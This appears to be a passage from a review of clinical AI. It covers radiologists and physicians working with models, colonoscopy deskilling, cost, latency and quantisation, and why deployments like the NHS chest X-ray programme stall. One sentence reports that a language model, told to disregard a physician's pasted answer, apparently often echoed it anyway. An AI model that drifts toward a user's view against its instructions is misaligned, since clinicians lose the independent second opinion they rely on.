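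Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI and skill did not predict which radiologists benefited from the model, so a hospital could not use them to decide who should have it. Yu and colleagues also show why other studies may have found that weak readers gain most. A radiologist who does badly on a few cases by chance will probably do better the next time, with or without AI. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases. The model's errors predicted benefit better, since radiologists did worse when its predictions were inaccurate.

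Experience does seem to help against plainly wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This is compatible with Yu's result, because experienced readers may lose less from bad advice but also gain less from good advice, so experience need not predict the net effect.

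### Why a clinician and a model can do worse than the model alone

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90 cases out of 100. A clinician reviews them all, corrects four of the ten wrong answers and overrules nine of the 90 right ones. She is four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one (40% against 10%), but her review reduces the number of right answers from 90 to 85. With a model this accurate, her review helps only if she is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. With a model that is right 98% of the time, she must be more than 49 times as likely.

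The physicians in Chanda's study would have scored higher by accepting every answer from the model, which was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%) according to the published counts. They kept their own wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where the model could have corrected it. They lost more correct answers by distrusting good advice than by trusting bad advice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial of 50 US physicians in which the same thing happened. Physicians with a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. In both studies, however, the questions already contained the relevant facts, as exam benchmarks do, and this favours the model. In a clinic, a doctor may overrule the model because the doctor knows something that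 was not in its input.

Agarwal and colleagues investigated why the radiologists in their study did not benefit from a model that was better than most of them. They found that the radiologists gave its predictions too little weight, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way towards the right estimate still moves in the right direction. The radiologists also treated the model's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

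For example, a radiologist might put the chance of disease at 30%, which is odds of 0.43 to 1. The model then gives a score that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If the score were independent of what she saw, the right calculation would be:

new odds = 0.43 × 4 = 1.71, or a probability of 63%

But the model's score probably reflects the same faint shadow she noticed. Among patients whose X-rays look like this to her, the score might be only 1.2 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it, and the correct probability would then be 34%.

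A radiologist who overlooks this overlap but gives the model half weight will multiply her odds by two, the square root of four, and reach an estimate of 46%. This is too high, even though she underweighted the model. If she treats patients whose risk is above 40%, she will treat someone she would correctly have left untreated without the model.

The predictions generally helped when the model was confident that a finding was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. They generally did harm when the model was unsure, or when the radiologist was already confident that the patient didn't have the condition. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Correctly combining the radiologists' judgments with the model's predictions would have given an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the model alone, so the radiologists did have useful information to add.

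### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

A clinician can't correct a model if she has lost the ability to do the task herself. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The main clinical evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*).

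The study covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. It ran from September 2021 to March 2022 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI and compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, before and after the centres introduced AI. HMP Global Learning Network reports that this rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5).

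Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that overreliance on AI might be part of the cause. A doctor who is used to a program that marks polyps may search the screen less actively when the program is off. But the study did not randomise which centres got AI, and it had no comparison centres without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautions that other factors might have influenced the findings.

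Patients may have differed between the periods before and after AI was introduced. Those aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of having an adenoma found, so a small change in the mix of ages could matter. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with 31% lower odds of detection, but this adjustment doesn't account for busier schedules or more tired doctors. The period after the introduction was also only a few months, which seems short for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though long enough to change a habit.

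Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it. A stronger study would introduce AI first at randomly chosen centres, then compare their unassisted colonoscopies with those done over the same months at centres still without AI. Researchers could also switch the AI off for a while to see whether detection recovered, which would help distinguish a lapse in attention from a lasting loss of skill.

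Even a real loss of skill might be acceptable if doctors always have the AI. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth, makes a similar point in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). He once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Years later, they can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

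The comparison works for AI that can handle its own failures. If a hospital relies on doctors to notice the failures, they need the old skill even when the software is running. Eric Poon of Duke Health told the same meeting that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is unavailable, and asked which skills clinicians must retain.

### Changing who decides, and when

A simple remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested this with 70 US physicians, who used a customised version of GPT-4 on written cases either before or after making their own assessment. The model then compared its reasoning with the physician's and pointed out disagreements. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance, compared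 with 75% using conventional resources alone. On final diagnoses and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first than when it went second.

This doesn't show which order is safer. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so physicians would usually score higher if either order led them to agree with it. To test whether physicians catch errors, a study would have to compare the two orders on cases where the AI was wrong. Answering first doesn't make physicians immune to wrong advice, since Chanda's physicians had all written down an answer before they saw it. It also doesn't ensure that they accept good advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists who made their own diagnosis first corrected between 35% and 47% of their mistakes after seeing the AI's suggestions.

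Everett's trial also suggests that a language model giving a second opinion can be influenced by the physician's first. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted in their own answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. The model was instructed to disregard the physician's view, but apparently it often didn't. A hospital can avoid this by having the model produce its assessment before it receives the physician's.

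Showing clinicians how uncertain the model is has had discouraging results so far. In Agarwal's study, radiologists saw probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, and uncertain predictions still made them less accurate. In Spitzer's study, a list of five possible diagnoses also conveyed uncertainty, but radiologists followed its first suggestion far too often when it was wrong. Withholding predictions near the middle of the probability scale may work better, although neither study tested that directly.

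There is less evidence on training. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the same 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the training didn't make them immune to errors, but not whether they did better than untrained physicians would have. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help more when physicians have had AI training or use a structured workflow. Everett's physicians gained more than those in the 2024 trial, which used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot. But 32% of the earlier group had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of Everett's, so familiarity may account for some of the difference.

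The remaining option is to stop asking clinicians to review every output. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate who should decide each case, given the model's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the model alone. Many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the model's help if radiologists had correctly combined its predictions with their own judgement, so better training could change this result. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who is one of Agarwal's co-authors, also argue for dividing the work, though they don't favour complete automation.

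Agarwal's calculation used past cases and a chest X-ray model from 2019, so the best division of cases between model and radiologists could be different for a current system. The Dutch mammography simulation applied the same idea more cautiously, letting the model decide only the cases it was certain about. Both depend on the model being right when it is confident, and dataset shift can make its confident predictions less reliable. A hospital that lets a model decide some cases alone would still need radiologists to read a random sample of them, because otherwise nobody could notice its mistakes.

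## How much computing, data and money does a clinical model need?

Someone has to pay the radiologists who read that random sample, and most other safeguards also use resources. Local retraining requires labelled cases, a silent trial requires staff, and an ensemble requires extra computing. Computing efficiency covers how long a model takes to answer and how much memory and energy it uses. Data efficiency concerns how many labelled cases developers need to reach a given accuracy. Cost efficiency compares what a tool achieves with the cost of buying, connecting and running it.

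A language model can cost far more to run than a conventional model, but it can often start without the labelled training cases that a conventional model needs. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) estimates that a language-model system making five calls per patient cost about $0.099 per patient, compared with $0.00000018 for a conventional model. For 100,000 patients, the totals would be about $9,900 and $0.02.

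### How long can the answer take?

A program that marks polyps during a colonoscopy has to keep up with the video, which at 30 frames a second allows about 33 milliseconds per frame. A marker that lags by half a second will point to the wrong place once the camera has moved. An emergency triage tool that moves suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's list has more time, but it must finish well before the radiologist would have reached the scan anyway. A minute is usually acceptable, but a result that takes half an hour may be useless. Overnight screening has the loosest time limit, since a computer with ten hours to read 600 mammograms can spend a minute on each.

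Large language models are far too slow for live video. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes 80,465 tasks on Scout, a Duke University tool that answers clinicians' questions from a patient's record. The median response took 40 seconds, and one in ten took more than two and a half minutes. Clinicians can wait that long when preparing for a clinic visit, but not during a resuscitation.

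Extra reasoning makes a model slower and doesn't always make it more accurate. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez et al., 2026) tested 14 open models offline on 1,664 questions about the records of breast-cancer patients. Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% correctly and never took more than 20 seconds. A similar model trained to reason at length answered 94.8% correctly and took up to 153 seconds. Energy use rises with running time. If the hardware draws 1,000 watts, the slowest answer would use about 5.5 watt-hours with Llama and 43 with the reasoning model.

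### On the device, in the hospital or in the cloud

| Where the model runs | Delay | Privacy | If the internet fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a scanner or laptop | No network delay, but weaker hardware | Data can stay on the device | Keeps working |
| On a hospital server | Short, unless many staff use it at once | Data can stay in the hospital | Works while the hospital's own network does |
| In the cloud | Adds a trip over the internet, but offers powerful hardware | Data leaves the building | Stops |

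A cloud service can be private. Burns, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle*, warn that outside connections raise the risk of exposing patient data, but they tested GPT-4 on a private, secured cloud at the University of Michigan. A hospital also has to check the software around the model. Security testers at Duke could not extract one patient's data from another's record, but they found that an early version of Scout relied on the EHR to control access to each record instead of running its own check. The security and governance review took four months.

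Where a tool runs also affects who can afford it. Raval, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening*, compared two programs in India, using the manufacturers' prices. The online one cost 25 rupees a scan plus one rupee for the internet connection. The offline one cost about 283,000 rupees per centre, or 18 rupees a scan across the 93,486 patients seen in a year at the six centres using it. On these figures, a centre needs about 10,900 patients a year before the offline program becomes cheaper. With 2,000 patients it would cost 142 rupees a scan, more than the roughly 100 rupees for a radiologist's reading. The offline total appears to leave out a server listed at 60,000 rupees a year, so the break-even point may be higher.

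### Fitting a model into less memory

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. With eight bits to a byte, 7 billion of them take up:

7 billion × 16 bits = 14 gigabytes (GB)

7 billion × 4 bits = 3.5 GB

The actual memory requirement is higher because the model also stores intermediate results for the text it processes, and these grow with the length of the record. In the Finnish tests, a 7-billion-parameter model used between 14.7 and 22.6 GB at 16 bits, and between 5.6 and 10.2 GB at 4 bits.

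Storing each parameter with fewer bits is called quantisation. In a common version, software takes the largest parameter in a group and divides the range into equal steps:

step = largest parameter / (2^(bits − 1) − 1)

If the largest parameter is 0.70, the step at 4 bits is 0.70/7, or 0.10, so a parameter of 0.26 rounds to 0.3 and one of 0.04 rounds to zero. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, and 0.26 rounds to 0.259.

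Pruning deletes parameters or whole units that have little effect on the output, and developers usually retrain the model somewhat afterward. Deleting scattered parameters saves time only if the hardware can skip them. In distillation, developers train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The small model can be fast but may lack abilities of the large one that the training examples didn't cover.

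### What compression can damage

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice tests, 8-bit versions lost at most 1.9% of their original score. At 4 bits, one medical model, Med42, fell from 61.0% to 56.9% on MedQA, while the other four hardly changed.

Twagirayezu and Mitra report that BioMistral, another medical model, lost 19.7% of its score on a second exam benchmark at 4 bits. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score fell from 21.3% to 17.1%, and both are below the roughly 25% that guessing should achieve. They also report a 27% loss for one model on emergency cases, based on 19 conversations that the model graded itself.

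The Finnish results contradict the recommendation to use 8 bits as a safe default. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 95.3% to 92.1% at 4 bits and to 65.1% at 8 bits. Rounding to 8 bits is finer than rounding to 4 and should do less damage, so rounding alone can't explain the larger drop. The 8-bit method may not have suited the large models, since most of the smaller ones were unharmed.

Compression can still be worthwhile when memory is limited. Qwen3-30B at 4 bits answered 94.1% of the Finnish questions correctly and needed at most 20.5 GB of memory. Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits needed slightly more and answered 79.9% correctly. A hospital with one modest graphics card may therefore do better with a large compressed model than a small uncompressed one.

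Compressing a model can worsen its calibration as well as its accuracy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), compressing Mistral-7B to 4 bits lowered its AUROC from 0.981 to 0.935 and raised its calibration error from 0.15 to 0.26. A hospital that compresses a model to keep patient data on its own hardware may therefore get less reliable probabilities.

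An unchanged average can also hide harm to some patients. *FairQuant* (Woergaard and Selvan, 2026) compressed a network that classifies skin lesions. At 4 bits, average accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 81.3% before compression, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, defined by recorded sex, grew from 0.8 to 5.7 percentage points. At 8 bits, the gap was 0.7 points. Woergaard and Selvan then gave more bits to the parts of the network that mattered most to any group and retrained it. At an average of 5 bits, the gap was 2.4 points and accuracy rose to 83.8%, though some of that gain probably came from the extra training.

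### Learning before anyone labels the data

Specialists' labels are expensive, but hospitals have huge numbers of unlabelled scans and notes. In pretraining, a model learns from these by solving tasks that don't need expert labels. It may predict a hidden word in a note, or recognise that two altered copies of an X-ray show the same patient. The model learns general patterns from these tasks, so developers need fewer labelled cases to teach it a diagnosis.

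In 2023, Shekoofeh Azizi and colleagues at Google tested a method that combines pretraining on ordinary photographs with pretraining on unlabelled medical images. The method needed between 1% and 33% of the labelled data from a new setting, depending on the task, to match conventional models retrained on all of those data.

Training on more labels can still improve a model, and is especially worthwhile when the labels already exist. At Michigan, Burns and colleagues asked GPT-4, without training it on local cases, to decide from clinic notes whether billing staff had recorded chronic kidney disease. It was right for 89.0% of notes, while a much smaller local model trained on 149,702 notes was right for 95.1%. For heart failure, GPT-4 was right for 75.4% and a local model trained on 94,965 notes for 94.7%. The local models took two minutes per test, while GPT-4 took four to six hours. However,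 GPT-4 is now old, and the test notes came from the same dataset that the hospital had used to develop its local models, which probably favoured them.

Large archives don't help much with rare events. Okken, Wanders and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an artificial intelligence algorithm for automated detection*, built a tool to find complications in the records of 6,564 heart procedures at a Dutch hospital. They had only two cases of damage to the nerve that controls the diaphragm, too few to train a useful model, so they relied on hand-written criteria for that complication.

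### When the requirements compete

Some safeguards multiply the computing a model needs. For example, estimating uncertainty with an ensemble of five models takes five times as much computing as running a single model. The extra computing costs a tiny fraction of a cent for a conventional risk score, but on live video it leaves less than 7 milliseconds to run each model on each frame, unless five processors run the models in parallel.

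Developers can reduce the computing needed by having the five models share most of their layers. An error in the shared layers then affects all five, so they may agree when they are wrong. Running one network several times with random parts switched off takes less memory and training, but no less running time. Distilling the ensemble into one model gives the fastest predictions, but the information about how much the five models disagreed is lost unless developers also train the new model to predict it.

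Explanations can take even more computing. Exact Shapley values for 20 features require running the model on all 2^20 (1,048,576) subsets of those features. At 10 milliseconds per run, explaining one prediction would take almost three hours. The usual shortcut is to average each feature's effect on the output over a random sample of the orders in which the features can be added. Each order takes 21 runs, so 100 orders take 21 seconds.

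This sampling is one reason SHAP results vary between runs. Halving the random error takes four times as many orders. Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues cite research that found methods of this kind prohibitively slow for complex neural networks. For scores built from decision trees, such as eCARTv5, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid trying every subset, but it doesn't work for neural networks.

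### What a tool costs to install and maintain

Licence fees are only part of the cost. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* puts them at roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year for one radiology application, before deployment. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* cites an estimate of $1.7 million over five years for a platform with four tools, or $425,000 per tool, including labour and service fees. A narrow tool can be much cheaper. The Dutch complication finder cost the hospital €20,000 to €30,000 to implement and costs €10,000 a year to run.

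Language models are getting cheaper per task, but total fees can still rise as use grows. At Duke, the median fee per task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.27 in early August and $0.09 in September. Yet estimated weekly fees rose from $4,025 just before the July rollout to $11,926 four weeks later, as more clinicians used the tool. Fees over 11 months totaled about $130,898.

Part of the saving per task came from reading less of the record. Searching the whole record cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days, and Duke replaced the whole-record option with a two-year window. A search limited to two years could miss a drug reaction documented only in a five-year-old note.

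Providers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) gives September 2026 list prices from $0.75 per million tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash to $10 for GPT-6 Astra. The number of tokens also varies with the language and the system. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the same text used 1.57 times as many tokens in Spanish as in English in one OpenAI system and 1.33 times as many in another.

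How a hospital uses a model can affect its cost more than the model's listed price does. Burns and colleagues estimated that replacing Michigan's local billing models with commercial language models would cost between $115,000 and $4.6 million a year. About 90% of the higher figure comes from one task that would process every note 1,000 times, once for each group of billing codes. Few hospitals would design the task that way if they were starting from scratch. Natarajan and colleagues cite a study in which putting 50 questions in one prompt cut costs up to 17-fold.

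A clinical tool needs staff even when the software is free. Natarajan and colleagues describe a note-writing tool that an academic health system offered to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user. A ten-person team handled installation, training and support. If each member cost $100,000 a year, the team would cost $1 million a year, or about $400 per clinician. *Clinical deployment environments* (2022) cites an estimate that the model makes up at most 5% of the code in a working system. The rest moves and checks the data, and someone has to update that code whenever the hospital changes its records system.

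### Small hospitals and low-income countries

Most of these costs are about as high for a small hospital as for a large one. A tool that costs $425,000 over five years costs $0.85 a scan at a hospital that uses it on 100,000 scans a year, and $17 a scan at one that uses it on 5,000. Paying per use avoids this problem, and fees can be modest. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports operating costs of about $493 to $986 a month for each of several hospitals in Taiwan. But a server suitable for hosting a large model locally can cost more than $200,000, which Natarajan and colleagues consider out of reach for many small hospitals and those that mainly serve poor patients.

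In low-income countries, the software may be the cheapest part of the service. *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening* (Harkare, Verjans and colleagues, 2026) costed a programme that X-rayed 20,023 people in South Africa and Lesotho. Screening cost about $20 per person, including $0.80 (4%) for the AI reading. Staff were the largest expense in South Africa, and vehicles were the largest in mountainous Lesotho.

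A more accurate model could save more than a cheaper one, because each false alarm leads to a confirmatory test, which cost $10.51, about 13 times as much as the AI reading. *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis* (Johnson, Isooba and colleagues, 2026) reports costs in Uganda of $4.41 per person for the initial screening and $1,299 per positive laboratory result, at an average of 47 people a day. The cost per positive result depended strongly on how many people were screened each day, because the team and equipment cost about the same on a quiet day.

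Clinics still need local expertise to use cheap software. In the South Africa and Lesotho trial, the researchers had to reset the AI score thresholds early on because the scores depended heavily on each site's X-ray equipment. Without someone who can do this, a clinic that buys the same program could miss cases or spend its budget on unnecessary tests.

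## Why do accurate tools go unused?

A hospital can pay for a tool, set its thresholds correctly and still see no change in care. Suppose a ward uses a score that predicts deterioration. At 10:00 a nursing assistant counts a patient's breathing rate and writes it on paper. She enters it in the EHR at 10:50, after her round, and the score crosses the alert threshold a minute later. The alert is shown to the next person who opens the record, a pharmacist checking a dose. He can't examine the patient or order a blood test, so he closes it. The patient's nurse sees the score at 11:40, but she had already called a doctor at 11:10 because the patient looked ill.

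An accuracy study would count this alert as correct if the patient did deteriorate. It still came almost an hour after the measurement that triggered it, went to someone who couldn't act on it, and then repeated what the nurse already knew.

Hospitals make different choices about who sees an output and when, even for similar tools. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a Singapore clinic where the result appears in the doctors' usual X-ray viewer. If the software classes an X-ray as normal, the doctor can act on it before a radiologist's report arrives the next day. If it classes the X-ray as abnormal, a radiologist reports it the same day. In the English programme described below, staff open the AI's result only after finishing their own reading. That order gives some protection against automation bias, but the software can't shorten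 the reading, so it can speed up care mainly by moving urgent X-rays up the queue.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year but had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's model could identify signs of the disease with over 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

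*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's use in 11 clinics. The researchers, who included Google staff, visited regularly over eight months, watched nurses at work and interviewed them.

Google designed the system to reject photographs too poor to grade reliably. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Under the original protocol, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs and resented sending patients away when they could see no sign of disease. If 8 in every 100 patients need a specialist and the software can't grade the photographs of 20, most referrals will be due to bad photographs.

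The system also had to upload each image to the cloud. One nurse said that she had screened only ten patients in two hours because the connection was slow, and that people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

During the study, the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records, and a bad photograph no longer led automatically to a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The model's accuracy seems to have been the smaller problem. A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found an accuracy of 94.7% in 7,651 patients.

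Several nurses also told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their assessments. The nurses hoped the software's result would back them up, a benefit that accuracy tests don't measure.

### Chest X-rays in the NHS

In July 2023 England's National Health Service (NHS) launched a £21 million fund to put AI for chest scans into 66 of its 124 acute hospital trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. The trusts bought the software through 12 regional networks. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from University College London, compares the plan with what happened in ten of these networks, three of which it examines in depth.

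| | Plan | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts agreed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied in depth |
| First use in care | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Trusts using the software | 66 | 24 by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

By July 2026 the number had reached 64, and the software supported one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026).

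Most causes of delay had little to do with the models. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some evaluators doubted they could tell the products apart. Losing suppliers disputed decisions, sometimes through legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Trusts also used different imaging systems and safety forms, so staff often had to repeat the technical work and approvals at each one. These staff were already overstretched, which was the reason for buying the software.

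Ramsay and colleagues identified dedicated project managers, clinical champions and shared IT systems as helpful. Their evidence comes mainly from interviews, meetings and documents, so it can't show how many weeks each factor added or saved.

### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

Once the software is running, a quicker X-ray report helps only if the next step can also happen sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the LungIMPACT trial, which covered 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. On the other days, it analysed the X-rays but didn't change their order.

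| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 73 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. NHS guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 scans in the whole trial met that limit. In a press release from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, Woznitza says the bottleneck is everything that happens after the reporting, rather than the reporting itself.

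Woznitza and colleagues call the lack of effect conclusive. This is fair for time to CT, where the confidence interval runs from 7% faster to 2% slower, but too strong for time to diagnosis. Only 558 people had lung cancer, so that interval is wider, from 17% faster to 16% slower, and a gain of a week is still possible.

In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. This cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 without relying on AI. The LungIMPACT sites were also allowed to review X-rays immediately, but they lacked the staff and scanner appointments to do it routinely.

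Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), which covers the second phase of the University College London evaluation, similarly reports better results at trusts without major shortages of CT capacity. Across the programme, some trusts followed up more patients after introducing AI and others followed up fewer, and nobody could explain the difference. Many trusts lacked the data to measure the effect. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

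Three months after the trial appeared, the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) credited the software with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for over four million patients. It said scans took an average of four days to analyse, down from eight days "for the most complex cases previously". If the four-day average includes simpler cases, the comparison exaggerates the gain. The comparison also measures how quickly scans are read, which LungIMPACT found had improved with no clear gain for patients later on.

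### Too many alerts

A busy clinician may also ignore a correct output because so many others were wrong. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours. In a 2017 study of US primary care, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit.

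Disagreements create similar work in imaging. In LungIMPACT, the software and the radiologist's report differed on 30% of X-rays. The published categories add up to 4,994 actionable findings among the 26,505 disagreements that experts reviewed (19%), so about four in five reviews led to no action. The actionable cases included people whom the reviewers would have sent for urgent investigation, 232 of whom had lung cancer. Woznitza and colleagues report a higher total of 6,750 actionable cases (23.9%), which seems to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

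The simplest way to reduce alerts is to raise the threshold, but this misses more patients, as happens with eCARTv5 at its high-risk setting. A hospital can also silence repeat alerts for a few hours, or suppress sepsis alerts for patients already on antibiotics. The second rule removes many alerts about known infections, but it would also block the alert for a patient who develops sepsis while taking antibiotics for something minor. Less urgent scores can go on a list that staff check at set times, so that only the most urgent ones interrupt them.

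Hospitals can also change who receives the alerts. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, sends its deterioration alerts to a remote team of nurses, who review the record and call the hospital only when they think someone should act. In 2020 Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported that deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower, after adjustment, at hospitals that had introduced the programme than at those still waiting for it. The hospitals did not introduce it in random order, so other differences may have contributed. Kaiser also had to pay for the nurses, which is easier for a system with 21 hospitals than for a single small hospital.

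### Why note-taking tools spread

AI note-taking tools record a visit and draft the note, which the doctor then edits and signs. Handler lists note drafting among the uses of AI that are already part of everyday care. Two randomised trials from 2025 suggest that the time saved varies a good deal.

At the University of California, Los Angeles, Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or no tool for two months. Compared with the group without a tool, time spent on each note fell by 9.5% with Nabla and 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could be due to chance. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day and spends five minutes on each would save just under ten minutes with Nabla. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of their visits, so the saving per visit with the tool may be larger.

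In Wisconsin, Majid Afshar and colleagues started 66 clinicians on a third product, Abridge, at randomly assigned times. Clinicians spent about half an hour less per day on documentation, and their burnout scores improved. The two trials measured time differently, so they don't show that Abridge is better.

Clinicians will use a model they can't explain. Doctors have quickly taken up note-taking tools built on language models that nobody can fully explain, while many risk scores that list contributing factors go unread. This doesn't establish that workflow matters more than explanation, because the tools differ in other ways too. A doctor who was in the room can check a draft note against her own memory, so she has less need for an explanation, but she can't check a prediction about tomorrow that way. The note-taking tool also saves her time, whereas a deterioration alert gives her more to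 do. To separate these factors, researchers would have to offer the same risk score with and without explanations, both at its usual point in the working day and at a more convenient one, and count how often clinicians act on it.

### What clinicians say and what they do

Most research on barriers relies on people's opinions or on remarks in studies of other subjects. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of AI in real imaging workflows. It sorted what helped or hindered the use of AI into 37 themes, 20 of which helped in some studies and hindered in others. Fit with the workflow was one of the main topics. For example, a tool can save time if it opens inside the usual viewer, but waste time if it needs a separate login.

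The review's evidence is weak. Of the 37 non-randomised studies, 32 had a serious or critical risk of bias, and most of the 38 studies overall were not designed to report barriers. The review is a good checklist for a hospital planning an installation, but it can't be used to rank the barriers by how much they reduce use.

The barriers people name can differ from what separates users of AI from non-users. In *ROECSG report*, Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 radiotherapy staff, mostly doctors and medical physicists. Of these, 68 used AI, mainly to outline organs on scans before treatment. Among the 42 people who described barriers in their own words, 38% mentioned transparency and 31% mentioned validation, the two most common topics. Yet users and non-users reported similar trust in AI and understanding of it. Users gave higher ratings than non-users for time saved, clarity of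 purpose and fit with their workflow.

This suggests that practical benefits matter more than transparency in getting people to start using a tool, but there were only 12 non-users, too few to detect moderate differences in trust. Users may also have noticed the time savings only after they started using the software. Sohn and colleagues conclude that usefulness builds trust more than technical understanding does, but in their data trust correlated about as strongly with understanding (0.51) as with time saved (0.57).

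Staff opinions about a tool's results can also be unreliable. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of X-ray prioritisation in the NHS, found that staff thought the software had largely succeeded in getting patients to a CT scan sooner, although some of their colleagues refused to use it. LungIMPACT measured the time to CT at other hospitals and found no difference. The first site may have had more CT capacity, or staff may have mostly remembered the patients for whom everything went quickly.

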